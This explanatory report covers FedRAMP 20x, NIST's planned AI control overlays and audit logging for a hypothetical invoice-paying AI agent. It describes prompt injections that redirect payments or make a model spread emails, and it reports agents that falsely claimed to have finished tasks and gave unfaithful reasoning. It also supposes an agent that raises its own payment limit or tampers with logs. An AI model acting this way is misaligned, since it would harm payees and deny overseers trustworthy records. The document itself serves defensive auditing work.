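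A program can verify that the agent's log has a field for the text the model read before each payment, and that the field is never empty. To find out whether that text is enough to explain a payment, someone has to pick a few unusual payments and try to explain them from the log.

### FedRAMP's move to indicators

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is making the largest attempt to shift assessment from documents to automatic checks. FedRAMP assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. On its established path, now called Rev5, a provider describes in writing how it meets each control in a baseline taken from SP 800-53, and an independent assessor checks the description.

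In late 2024, a final FedRAMP authorisation took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and FedRAMP (2025) described itself at that time as "a program operating in crisis". Only a little over 350 cloud services had completed the process in 13 years. In July 2024 the Office of Management and Budget had told FedRAMP to automate and to bring in many more services, and in March 2025 FedRAMP announced a new path called 20x.

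A provider on the 20x path shows that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators, each an outcome stated in about a sentence. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that the provider manages its configurations through automation and persistently reviews them for drift (unplanned departures from intended settings). FedRAMP links this indicator to CM-6 and several other controls. Where a Rev5 provider might write a page on how its staff manage settings, a 20x provider might run an hourly script that compares live settings with approved ones and share the results with its customers and FedRAMP.

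Other indicators are harder to check with a script, such as whether executives support the provider's security goals and whether staff training is effective. FedRAMP doesn't link the first to any SP 800-53 control. Its second pilot allowed for this difficulty by requiring providers to automate the validation of at least 70% of the indicators, rather than all of them, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

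### What the pilots found

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and covered low-impact services. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that it received 26 complete submissions and that reviewers finished 13 in that time. The FedRAMP timeline lists 12 initial authorisations. A second pilot, for moderate-impact services, ran from November 2025 to March 2026. It received 14 submissions and led to eight initial authorisations, with more to follow.

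These numbers are good evidence that capable providers can build automatic checks and that FedRAMP can review them. FedRAMP also concluded that indicators improve "confidence and overall security", but the pilots can't support that, because its reports on them don't compare breaches or undetected faults between the two paths. Ordinary providers would probably find building these checks harder than the participants did. The largest group in the first pilot sold governance, risk and compliance software, so they specialize in demonstrating compliance. The second pilot was open only to companies that had passed the first, AI services with priority, and a few kinds of critical service, including compliance tools.

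Assessors had the most trouble. After the first pilot, FedRAMP decided that assessors' control-by-control approach would have to change entirely. After the second, it reported that assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be. This is probably because CM-6 comes with six determination statements and a list of evidence, while an indicator is a single sentence that each provider can satisfy in its own way.

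When checks are automated, the assessor therefore has to judge whether the script checks the right setting on every machine, rather than judging each setting directly. If the finance office has four servers and its script covers three, the dashboard won't show a wrong setting on the fourth. In FedRAMP's second pilot, assessors read the code behind the checks, and providers clearly defined what would count as a failure. These practices address this problem and also sped up reviews.

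Participants in the second pilot found it confusing that some indicators merely repeated FedRAMP's own rules, and FedRAMP has since removed ten of these indicators.

### 20x in late 2026

FedRAMP issued its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June. The rules sort certifications into classes. Class A is an entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels. According to the assessment firm Schellman (2026), Class A certifications under FedRAMP 20x began in August, and the path opened to Classes B and C on 31 August.

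The AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification under 20x at the start of November. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, also counted seven Class A certifications and nearly 100 products in the process, but no full certifications in Class B or D. About two dozen services, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government, hold certifications from the pilots. 20x is therefore in use on a small scale, and there is little experience yet of how well its checks work over a year or two of changes.

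Rev5 remains open and is adopting some of the same methods. Rev5 providers have had to supply machine-readable packages since 30 September, according to the vendor Knox Systems.

### How quickly an assessment ages

Providers on the Rev5 path have an independent assessment every year. A system that changes weekly goes through 52 configurations in that time, and the assessor sees one of them. NIST expects agencies to monitor their controls between assessments, but if that monitoring is weak, the yearly report may be the only evidence an official has.

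If someone is equally likely to break one of the invoice agent's settings on any day of the year, the next annual assessment will be six months away on average, and the agent will handle about 365,000 invoices before then. A daily scan would find the fault after half a day on average, or about 1,000 invoices.

FedRAMP's 2026 rules require a provider applying for certification to submit a package showing the state of its service as checked within the previous seven days (FedRAMP, 2026). The rules also broaden what FedRAMP used to call continuous monitoring (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) encourage agencies to review providers' current data automatically.

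Even frequent checks miss some changes. A midnight scan will miss a payment limit that somebody raises at nine in the morning and restores at five, unless the system also logs every change. More seriously for an agent, the vendor may update the model without changing its name. Every setting still matches its approved value and every scan passes, but the agent may treat a suspicious invoice differently than it did last week. To detect that, the office has to run invoices through the agent again after each update, using enough of them to reveal an error that happens once in a thousand.

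## NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST decided to write overlays for AI after feedback at a workshop on AI and cybersecurity. NIST (2025) released a concept paper for the project, COSAiS, on 14 August 2025 and opened a Slack channel where anyone could comment. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explained in slides for a webinar, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, that existing guidelines were often "very high-level" and that organisations needed ones that assessors could check consistently.

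NIST doesn't think AI needs a new catalogue. Pillitteri and Vassilev expected the controls for AI to be largely the same as those for other software. But NIST also argues in its concept paper, quoted by MeriTalk, that AI systems "introduce different security challenges and risks than traditional software", and the overlays are meant to address these.

The concept paper proposes five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI development. In an annotated outline for a January 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) arranged them into four volumes, with an introductory report on the method.

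| Planned report | Subject | Example of what it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | How NIST chose and tailored the controls |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Forecasting when machines will fail, screening job applicants |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Summarising documents for staff |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Protecting a model while building it |
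| IR 8605D | Using single agents and multi-agent systems | An office assistant that makes calendar entries |

The volumes are due in that order, which puts agents last.

### Single agents and multi-agent systems

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agent systems as pursuing complex goals by making decisions and acting with limited human supervision. It describes multi-agent systems in nearly the same way, except that several agents coordinate their actions. According to ExecutiveGov, the concept paper's example of an agent is an "enterprise copilot" that creates calendar entries or streamlines workflows.

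The invoice agent is a single agent by this definition, though it can do far more damage than a calendar assistant. If the finance office split the work between one agent that reads invoices and another that pays them, it would have a multi-agent system. The reading agent might then pass on an instruction hidden in an invoice, and the paying agent, which never saw the invoice, would have no way to tell where the instruction came from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack, in which an email instructs the model reading it to send similar emails to all the user's contacts. IR 8605D will therefore need controls on what agents send each other as well as on what each agent can do.

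### From attacks to controls

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, is also the starting point for NIST's method. Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022. Three kinds of attack recur in the January outline. In poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model or its training data. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as when an applicant words a résumé to fool a screening program. In model extraction, the attacker learns about the model's inner workings by querying it.

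NIST matches these attacks to controls that might prevent or limit them. One attack usually needs several controls. For model poisoning, Pillitteri and Vassilev suggested least privilege, control over configuration changes, integrity checks on software, and checks on suppliers, among others.

NIST then marks which of these controls are in the moderate baseline and assumes that the organisation already has them. It also assumes that the AI system is moderate-impact and that the organisation has a working security programme. In the method from the 2025 webinar, each organisation instead compared the controls it needed with those it had. Assuming a baseline lets NIST write one overlay for everybody, but the overlay won't reveal gaps in an organisation's baseline. NIST asked for alternatives to this assumption and said it would revisit it.

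Finally, NIST tailors the controls to the use case. This includes controls in the baseline if they need adapting to AI.

For the invoice agent, the method might begin with indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015 in the taxonomy). Relevant controls would include SI-10 on checking inputs, AC-6 on least privilege, and AC-3(2) on approval by two people. The first two are in the moderate baseline, so NIST would assume that the office has them and would explain how they apply to an agent. AC-3(2) is not in any baseline, so the overlay would have to add it.

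Because the taxonomy starts from attacks, it leaves out failures that happen without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. If an agent wrongly pays one honest invoice in a thousand, the mapping would not lead NIST to add a control for that error. The tailoring may still cover some of these failures, since the outline's text on CM-4, the control on analysing the impact of changes, mentions drift and accuracy.

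The 2025 taxonomy also covers agents only briefly, in two paragraphs where Vassilev and colleagues say that research on agent security is in its early stages. Their advice on prompt injection is more useful. Since no current defence stops every technique, they suggest that designers assume an attack is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material, which for the finance office means every invoice.

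### The entry for AC-6

The outline contains a template for overlay entries. AC-6, which NIST writes there as AC-06, is the first control to use it.

| Field | What the AC-6 entry contains |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege |
| In the moderate baseline | Yes |
| Stage of the AI life cycle | Continuous, meaning training, deployment and maintenance |
| Assumptions | The AI system may share the organisation's existing system for managing identities and access |
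| Tailoring | New discussion text |
| Related attacks | Model poisoning and data poisoning |

The tailoring field can hold recommended parameter values, changes to the control's wording or discussion, further related controls, and extra references. For AC-6, NIST changes only the discussion. The new text extends least privilege to non-human identities, including AI agents, and advises organisations to "consider assigning unique, non-shared identities" to training pipelines and other automated parts of the system.

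Suppose the finance office runs two invoice agents, one for domestic suppliers and one for foreign ones, and both sign in with the same account. AC-6's control statement requires the office to allow only the access that users, and programs acting for them, need for their tasks. The shared account can satisfy that statement if both agents need the same payment rights, but the account name doesn't show which agent made a payment. The new text would have warned the office about this, but an assessor couldn't fail the office on AC-6 for ignoring the warning.

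### What the 11 worked entries change

NIST filled in the template for 11 controls and control enhancements. All 11 entries change the discussion, and none changes the control text. The entry for RA-5 also recommends a parameter value.

| Control | Subject | In the moderate baseline | Attacks NIST links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | Least privilege | Yes | Model and data poisoning |
| CM-2 | Baseline configuration | Yes | Targeted and model poisoning |
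| CM-4 | Impact analyses | Yes | Evasion |
| RA-5 | Vulnerability scanning | Yes | Targeted and model poisoning |
| SA-11(2) | Developers' threat modelling | No | Data poisoning, evasion, supply chain attacks |
| SA-15(1) | Quality metrics for development | No | Evasion |
| SA-15(8) | Reuse of threat information | No | Evasion |
| SC-5(3) | Detecting denial of service | No | Model extraction |
| SC-7(10) | Preventing data theft | No | Model extraction and other privacy attacks |
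| SI-3(8) | Detecting unauthorised commands | No | Model poisoning |
| SI-4(2) | Automated monitoring | Yes | Model extraction |

The mapping is still rough. SC-5(3) covers attacks that overload a system, but NIST links it only to model extraction, a privacy attack, although the taxonomy has a category for attacks on availability. The text of the SI-4(2) entry mentions poisoning and evasion, but the entry's list of attacks includes neither.

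For an assessor, the entries fall into three groups. The first group, AC-6, CM-2, CM-4 and SI-4(2), is already in the moderate baseline. The overlay adds only discussion text to these controls, so an organisation that adopts it has no new requirements to be assessed on for them.

RA-5 is a little stronger. One of its blanks sets how often an organisation scans for vulnerabilities. NIST recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. If an organisation adopts this recommendation, an assessor can ask for proof of a scan after the last significant model change. The organisation still decides how long the intervals are and which changes count as significant.

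The other six are outside the moderate baseline, so selecting them gives the assessor new statements to check, which is the largest practical effect the outline would have. But these are existing statements, written with other systems in mind. SI-3(8), for example, requires an organisation to detect unauthorised operating system commands sent through the kernel, the core of the operating system. NIST's new discussion instead advises organisations to inspect the data going into a model for system-level commands, much as websites check for database commands that an attacker has typed into a form. An assessor could test SI-3(8) by running a forbidden command on the server and waiting for a warning, and an organisation could pass that test without inspecting the model's input.

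Applying the same advice to agents wouldn't be enough either, because an invoice line saying that a supplier has changed banks is ordinary English and contains no system command.

These 11 entries are only examples for a workshop. NIST described them as a subset meant to illustrate the level of detail, and listed 48 more controls and enhancements that it might include. The template allows changes to control text, although no entry makes one. NIST also asked reviewers to look for gaps, including places where the overlay might need controls that SP 800-53 doesn't have. The finished volumes could therefore be much more demanding, and the count is weak evidence of what they will contain.

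NIST also has a practical reason to keep the control text unchanged. Pillitteri and Vassilev cited overlays' ability to use the existing assessment procedures in SP 800-53A as an advantage. Those procedures break the existing text into determination statements, so any new wording would need new statements. But if NIST keeps both the text and the procedures, assessors will check AI systems for much the same things as any other software. That would do little for the project's goal of assessing AI risks consistently.

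### Enhancements without their base controls

The catalogue requires an organisation that selects an enhancement to implement its base control too. The outline includes the enhancement SC-7(10), on preventing data theft, but not its base control SC-7, on protecting network boundaries. NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented SC-7 in the IT system underneath the AI, so the overlay can list only what AI adds.

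Six enhancements in the table are outside the moderate baseline, but that baseline contains all their base controls, so for them the assumption is consistent with the rest of the method. However, the longer list NIST is considering includes SA-17(3), on formally showing that a design matches its specification. Only the high baseline contains SA-17, so an organisation could implement the whole moderate baseline without it, and NIST's assumption about base controls would then be wrong.

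Even when a base control is in place, it may not cover the model. Pillitteri and Vassilev pointed out that organisations don't apply every control to every component. The finance office might protect its own network boundary but rent its model from a vendor outside it. SC-7 would then cover the office's servers, but every request to the model would still send supplier bank details outside that boundary. An organisation using the overlay should check that each assumed control covers the AI components before relying on it.

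### Late drafts

NIST is behind schedule on the overlays. It first aimed to issue a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, according to its answers to questions about the project. In the January outline, it moved the drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. NIST's project page, last updated on 20 October, lists nothing newer than the January outline, and neither draft had appeared by early December.

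NIST planned to release drafts of the remaining volumes through 2026 and 2027 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The first two volumes are at least five months late, so that schedule looks optimistic for IR 8605D, and a finance office that already has an agent paying invoices can't wait for it.

The material for that volume is improving, though. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the attack taxonomy. The draft concentrates on agents, indexes attacks on them separately, and is open for comment until 18 December. If NIST uses it for IR 8605D, the mapping can start from attacks on agents rather than the attacks on models in general that make up most of the 2025 edition.

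### What an agency can use now

Like any overlay, NIST's will be voluntary unless a law, policy or contract requires them. NIST presents them as a starting point, of which organisations can use as much or as little as they like.

Meanwhile, an agency can tailor SP 800-53 for itself. The January outline can help, but mainly as a checklist. Its 59 controls and enhancements don't include AC-3(2) or AU-4(1), both of which would suit the invoice agent. The outline may omit them because it covers predictive AI, such as a model that ranks job applicants, rather than agents that make payments.

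Some of NIST's other work is further along. The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, follows the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's voluntary list of security outcomes for organisations. It can help an agency decide which risks to focus on, but the agency still needs controls to achieve those outcomes. NIST is also working on how agents identify themselves to other systems, which Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, treats as a foundation for using agents.

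The most specific recent guidance on agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It offers ten voluntary practices for preventing, detecting and recovering from incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, and checking containment before restarting an agent. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also suit those that deploy them. They refer to the Cybersecurity Framework, so an agency would have to work out which SP 800-53 controls correspond to each practice.

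NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. An invoice agent that raised its own payment limit to clear a backlog would meet this definition, but one that paid a thief because of a hidden instruction would not, because an attacker directed the payment. The attack taxonomy covers hidden instructions but not agents acting on their own, so an agency needs both documents.

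Until IR 8605D is published, the finance office can make the outline's advice binding on itself. It could turn the suggestion about separate identities into a requirement, in its own version of AC-6, that each agent sign in with an account no other agent or person uses. An assessor would then have to check the accounts, and the two agents that share one would fail.

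## Audit controls and what they require of an agent

Giving each invoice agent its own account helps an investigator only if the finance office also records what each account does. The AU family covers that record. NIST assigns the family's main controls to the baselines as follows, listed in the order an organisation would work through them.

| Control | What it covers | Baselines | Enhancements added |
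|---|---|---|---|
| AU-2 | Which events to log | All three | None |
| AU-3 | What each record contains | All three | AU-3(1) from moderate |
| AU-12 | Producing the records | All three | AU-12(1) and (3) at high |
| AU-4 | Storage space | All three | None |
| AU-11 | How long to keep records | All three | None |
| AU-5 | What to do when logging fails | All three | AU-5(1) and (2) at high |
| AU-6 | Reviewing the records | All three | AU-6(1) and (3) from moderate, AU-6(5) and (6) at high |
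| AU-9 | Protecting the records | All three | AU-9(4) from moderate, AU-9(2) and (3) at high |
| AU-10 | Proving who acted | High only | None |

AU-10 is only in the high baseline, so the moderate-impact invoice agent would run without it unless the office added it. AU-14, which covers recording whole user sessions, and AU-16, which covers coordinating logs with other organisations, are not in any baseline, though an office that uses an agent has reasons to want both.

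### Choosing the events

AU-2 requires an organisation to list the events its system can log, consult others who need the information, choose which events to log, explain why those are enough to investigate an incident, and review the choice at an interval it sets. NIST's examples of events include password changes, failed logons and the use of administrator privileges.

A short list of logged events would be enough for the old payment program, because an investigator could find its steps in the code. The invoice agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the office has to log them: each document the agent opens, each exchange with the model, each tool call, each permission decision, each approval by a member of staff, and the reason the run ended. The office should also log refused calls. If an agent that has never tried to edit the supplier file tries to after opening an email, the email probably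 contained an instruction.

NIST allows an organisation to build a logging capability and leave it off until it is needed. Its example is logging every file access, which can slow a system down. This works less well for an agent, because the text the model read is lost at the end of the run unless the software saves it. If a supplier later complains about a missing payment, switching on detailed logging won't recover that text, and a second run on the same invoice may go differently.

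The written explanation is the most useful part for an assessor. An office that logs only payments must explain why payments alone would support an investigation, and an assessor can pick a payment and ask the office to trace it back to the email that prompted it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes a similar approach in its Logging Reference Architecture, new guidance for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the guidance centres on whether an agency can use its logs to detect and reconstruct an attack.

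### A complete record of one payment

AU-3 requires each audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any "individuals, subjects, or objects/entities" involved. A subject can be a program, so the agent's account name arguably meets the last requirement.

An account name is less informative for an agent than for a clerk, whom an investigator can identify and question. Several copies of the agent may be running under the same account, and the vendor may have recently replaced the model or a developer may have edited the instructions. The investigator therefore needs to know which copy acted, which model it used and what instructions it had.

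AU-3 has no blank for requiring extra fields, but AU-3(1) has one for "additional information". NIST suggests using it for the access rules the system applied and the individual identities behind a group account. The finance office can list the agent's extra fields there, and an assessor must then check for them. AU-3(1) starts at the moderate baseline, so the owner of a low-impact agent would have to add it.

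Here is an invented record of one payment, with the requirement that each field helps to meet.

| Field | Value | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Payment submitted | AU-3, type |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07:31.482 UTC | AU-3, when |
| Location | Payment server 2 | AU-3, where |
| Source | Agent server 1, run 8841, call 12 of 12 | AU-3, source |
| Outcome | Accepted, payment reference P-55203 | AU-3, outcome |
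| Account | invoice-domestic | AU-3, identity |
| Acting for | Dana Reyes, head of accounts payable | AU-3(1) |
| Agent instance | Domestic invoice agent, copy 3 | AU-3(1) |
| Model version | Version identifier returned by the vendor with the reply | AU-3(1) |
| Instructions | Version 41 | AU-3(1) |
| Tool call | Submit payment: supplier 2207, invoice 7719, order 3316, $4,180, bank account ending 0938 | AU-3(1) |
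| Bank account on supplier file | Ending 4471 | AU-3(1) |
| Permission decision | Allowed: order matched, amount under $5,000 | AU-3(1) |
| Text the model read | Hashes and locations of the email, the attachment, the order and the supplier's entry | AU-3(1) |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, which comes out differently if anyone changes the file.

This payment passed every check but went to an account ending in 0938 instead of the supplier's account, which ends in 4471. An investigator can follow the last field to the attachment and find the line that announced a change of bank. A log with only the six items in AU-3 would have shown a routine payment.

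Dana Reyes appears in the record because she is responsible for the agent, though she never saw the invoice. If a clerk had asked the agent to handle the invoice, the record would have to name the clerk. When agents pass work to each other, the record has to show the whole chain of delegation.

### Which component writes the record

AU-12 requires the system to record the chosen events with the chosen content, and to let named staff select what each component logs. For an agent, it matters a lot which component writes the records.

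The model shouldn't write its own audit record. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the system showed they had not. A log that the model wrote about itself could contain the same mistakes. In the record above, the payment system should supply the outcome, and the software around the model should supply the tool call and the list of texts.

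Someone then has to join these records. AU-12(1), which applies only at the high baseline, requires a single trail with records from different components in time order. A simpler measure is to give each invoice a run number that every component includes in its records. Time stamps alone may not be precise enough to show the order of events. AU-8, the control on time stamps, lets the organisation choose their precision, and an agent that makes 24,000 calls in an eight-hour day makes nearly one a second. With several copies running at once, stamps in whole seconds would often leave the order unclear.

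The model vendor's log is harder to join to the others. NIST notes in its discussion of AU-16 that when a request crosses into another organisation's system, that system often records only that the request came from an authorised source. The vendor's log might therefore identify the agency but not the agent or the invoice. The office can ask the vendor, preferably before signing the contract, to record the office's run numbers.

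### SA-15(13) and common formats

One addition in Release 5.2.0, SA-15(13), Logging Syntax, covers the format of logs. It is in the family on acquiring systems, so it applies to whoever builds the software. According to myctrl.tools' *SA-15(13) Logging Syntax*, the organisation must require the developer to use a secure logging format, and the organisation defines the format, the event types and the level of detail. csf.tools' *SA-15(13): Logging Syntax* lists the enhancement as not part of any baseline.

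The log format is one of three blanks in the enhancement, although NIST said in its announcement that the enhancement "defines an electronic format" for recording security events, to help teams reconstruct incidents faster. Two agencies could fill that blank differently and produce logs that no single program can read.

The older AU-12(2), which is also in no baseline, requires a system-wide trail in a standard format. NIST lets organisations convert records to that format after the system has written them, but conversion can't restore what the developer never recorded, such as a permission decision. SA-15(13) is more useful for an agent because it applies while the developer is still writing the software. The finance office could write the fields in the table above into its supplier contract as the required level of detail.

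There is no settled format for an agent's audit records. One candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records programs produce about their own operation. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for the agent, the model and the tool, but in 2025 the project still marked them as in development. An office that adopted them would probably have to add fields for the permission decision and the person the agent acts for. NIST offers little help, since its latest final guide to log management dates from 2006 and the revision has been a draft since October 2023, according to its *Log Management* page.

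### The storage sum

A record like the one above takes up about 2 kB. At 24,000 tool calls a day, the office would store 48 MB of records a day. Saving the model's full input at each call, at perhaps 40 kB per call, would add 960 MB a day.

| Retention period | 2 kB per call | 40 kB per call |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 48 MB | 960 MB |
| Six months | 9 GB | 175 GB |
| One year | 18 GB | 350 GB |
| 30 months | 44 GB | 876 GB |
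| Six years | 105 GB | 2.1 TB |

Even the largest of these figures fits on one ordinary disk drive, so cost is a weak reason for leaving the text out. The office can also avoid most of the repetition by saving only the final version, because agent software typically sends the model the whole history of the run at every step. The text at call 12 therefore includes nearly everything from the first 11 calls. If the text grows steadily from 5 kB at the first call to 75 kB at the last, it averages 40 kB, and saving it at all 12 calls takes 480 kB per invoice. Saving only the final version takes 75 kB, which cuts the daily total from 960 MB to 150 MB.

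### Federal retention rules

AU-11 lets organisations choose how long to keep audit records, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) limits that choice for federal agencies. On 22 May 2026, OMB replaced its 2021 logging rules after finding that keeping vast amounts of data was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new memo, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), requires agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts must be able to query searchable logs immediately, while retrievable logs may first need a step such as moving them out of an archive. The memo exempts national security systems and some defence and intelligence systems.

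The finance office's completed version of AU-4 required 90 days of searchable storage, a figure taken from FedRAMP. That is below the new minimum, so the office should raise it to six months.

However, the memo is inconsistent on this point. The third of the four levels above zero on its maturity scale requires only three months of searchable logs. Agencies must reach that level within 320 days of CISA publishing its architecture. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, dates publication to 20 August, which puts the deadline in early July 2027. An agency with 90 days of searchable logs could reach the required level and still miss the stated minimum. Keeping six months of searchable logs meets both requirements and takes only 9 GB for the short records.

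Even after keeping its logs for the minimum period, an agency needs a schedule approved by the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) before it can destroy them. NARA's *Federal Records Management* page explains that the 2021 memo gave agencies no authority to destroy records. NARA's *General Records Schedule 3.2*, as issued in Transmittal 33, lets agencies destroy cybersecurity event logs at 30 months, or later if they have a business use for them. However, it defines those logs as the ones required by the 2021 memo, which is no longer in force. The office should therefore ask its records officer whether this item still covers its logs. Its six-year archive would be within the rule either way if the office has a business reason for it.

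### The privacy cost of logging prompts

The 40 kB of text contains suppliers' bank details, the home addresses of people who trade from home, and whatever else was in the email thread. NIST warns under AU-3 that a log can expose personal information, especially if it "records inputs", and an agent's prompts are inputs. The organisation may also have to hand over stored text later. Under AU-11, NIST tells organisations to consider freedom of information requests, subpoenas and law enforcement actions when they decide what to retain.

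AU-3(3), which is in the privacy baseline but none of the security baselines, limits personal information in logs to the elements identified in the organisation's privacy risk assessment. An office that logs an agent's whole prompts can't easily comply, because those prompts may include emails from strangers, and the office can't know in advance what personal information they will contain.

The closest control to this kind of recording is AU-14, which covers capturing the content of a user's session. NIST expects organisations to consult lawyers and privacy officials about session capture, and to activate it only in well-defined situations, such as when a particular person is under suspicion. The office wants to record the content of every agent run in case one turns out to matter, so it would routinely use a measure that NIST reserves for exceptional cases.

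NARA's schedule offers a precedent for deleting the full text sooner than the short records. Agencies may destroy full copies of network traffic after 72 hours but must keep event logs for 30 months. Until it deletes the full text, the finance office could hold it in a separate store that fewer people can open. The office probably has to keep the invoices anyway as financial records, so their text would still be available after the deletion. The hash in the short record would confirm that the filed invoice is the one the model read.

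The 90-day period suggested earlier for keeping the full text now looks too short. Vought requires logs that let an agency determine how an attacker got in. In a prompt injection, the attacker gets in through a piece of text, so the office would struggle to argue that the text isn't part of the log. Keeping the full text for one year is safer and would take about 55 GB at 150 MB a day.

### When logging fails

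When logging fails, AU-5 requires an alert to named staff within a set time, plus any further actions the organisation chooses. NIST's examples of further actions are overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down and ceasing to generate records. An organisation may also choose to take no further action.

Unlike a clerk, the agent can't say afterwards roughly what happened while logging was down, so an unlogged afternoon might leave 1,000 payments that nobody can explain. AU-5(4) requires a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced mode of operation, when logging fails and there is no backup. No baseline includes it, presumably because stopping a hospital system or a power plant could do more harm than losing some records. The invoice agent has a low availability rating, so the office should add AU-5(4). In the reduced mode, the agent could keep matching invoices to orders but make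 no payments.

Overwriting the oldest records would be a poor choice for this agent. Anyone can email it, and if the office saves full text, an attacker could send enough long attachments to fill the disk and erase the record of an earlier theft.

The office should also decide what counts as a failure. If the vendor changes the format of its replies, the software may keep writing records but leave the model version blank. An ordinary alarm would not go off, because the disk has space and the program is running. A check for empty fields would catch the fault on the first invoice.

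### Reviewing 24,000 records a day

AU-6 requires the organisation to define "inappropriate or unusual activity" and to review its records for signs of it at a set frequency. Spending five seconds on each of the agent's records would take 33 hours a day, so the organisation needs a definition that a program can apply. It could cover a payment to a bank account that isn't on the supplier file, a refused tool call, or a run with far more than 12 calls.

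These rules have to check the details of each call, because the agent submits 2,000 payments a day and only the account number distinguishes the theft. AU-6(8) similarly requires a full-text analysis of privileged commands, including their parameters, on a separate system. No baseline includes AU-6(8), and it is debatable whether an agent's payment counts as a privileged command. The office can avoid that question by writing its own rule into the blank in AU-6.

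At the moderate baseline, AU-6(3) also requires the office to compare records held in different places. Comparing the mail server's log with the payment log could show that five suppliers' bank details changed in one week after emails from the same address, which no single payment record would reveal.

### Written reasoning as evidence

AU-3 doesn't require a record of why anything happened. An organization that runs an agent may want to add one, because many models write out their reasoning before they call a tool. The log might contain a sentence such as "the supplier has changed banks, so I will use the new account". An investigator could use that as a lead and check the invoice.

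The model's reasoning is much weaker as proof, because it is more output from the model under investigation and nothing guarantees that it includes everything that influenced the payment. In experiments where researchers slipped a hint into a question, models often relied on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. So an investigator who finds no mention of a suspicious instruction can't conclude that it had no effect. Some vendors also return only a summary of the reasoning, so the investigator doesn't see the full text.

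The office can get better evidence by experiment. It runs the saved text through the same model 100 times on a copy of the system, then another 100 times with the line about the new bank account removed. If the agent pays the wrong account in 90 of the first set and none of the second, the line caused the payments, whatever the reasoning contains. The test requires the full text, the instructions and access to the same model version. The vendor may retire that version within months, so the office should run the test soon after finding the problem. By the time the record has been archived for six years, the model named in its version field will probably be unavailable.

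The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping for a year, like the rest of the text. Reviewers should treat it as an account that may be wrong and check it against the payment system's records.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

AU-9 requires the organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone if it detects any of these. An agent that could edit its log could remove the evidence of its mistakes, even if it had no motive to hide them. It might follow an instruction in an email to edit the log, or delete log files while trying to free up disk space.

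The risk of an agent tampering with its logs depends on its tools. An agent that can only read email, look up orders and submit payments cannot reach a log file. One with a general command line may be able to change anything its account can change. The control's use of the word "unauthorised" is a weakness, because if the account has full rights over the log folder, a deletion by the agent is arguably authorised.

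AU-9(4), which is in the moderate baseline, closes part of this gap by letting only a chosen subset of privileged users manage logging. NIST's reason is that privileged users who are themselves audited may interfere with the records, and the same applies to an agent. The office should fill in the control's blank with staff roles and no agent accounts. It could also add AU-6(7), which specifies whether each user or process may read, append to or delete audit information. The agent's software only needs to append records.

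The stronger AU-9 enhancements are in the high baseline only. AU-9(2) requires logs to be stored on a separate system, so that someone who compromises the agent's server doesn't also get the log. AU-4(1) also moves logs to another system, but NIST intends it mainly for systems with limited storage and names AU-9(2) as the enhancement for confidentiality and integrity. AU-9(3) requires cryptographic protection, such as signed hashes that reveal any edit. The agent must not have access to the signing key, or it could alter a record and sign it again.

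The federal logging memo partly overrides the baselines here. The maturity level that agencies must reach by July 2027 includes encrypting logs and regularly hashing them, even for moderate and low systems. FedRAMP's approach is looser. Its *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) has an indicator on giving people only the log access they need, only when they need it, but the indicator is optional.

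### An agent that audits agents

Since nobody can read 24,000 records a day, an office might use a second agent to review the first. Maiti describes a healthcare technology company that did something similar with nine agents. One of them, called Tony, scanned all nine machines for exposed passwords, loose file permissions and settings that had drifted apart. In its first audit, in March 2026, it found four serious problems, including 12 sets of credentials in one startup file, and corrected them the same day.

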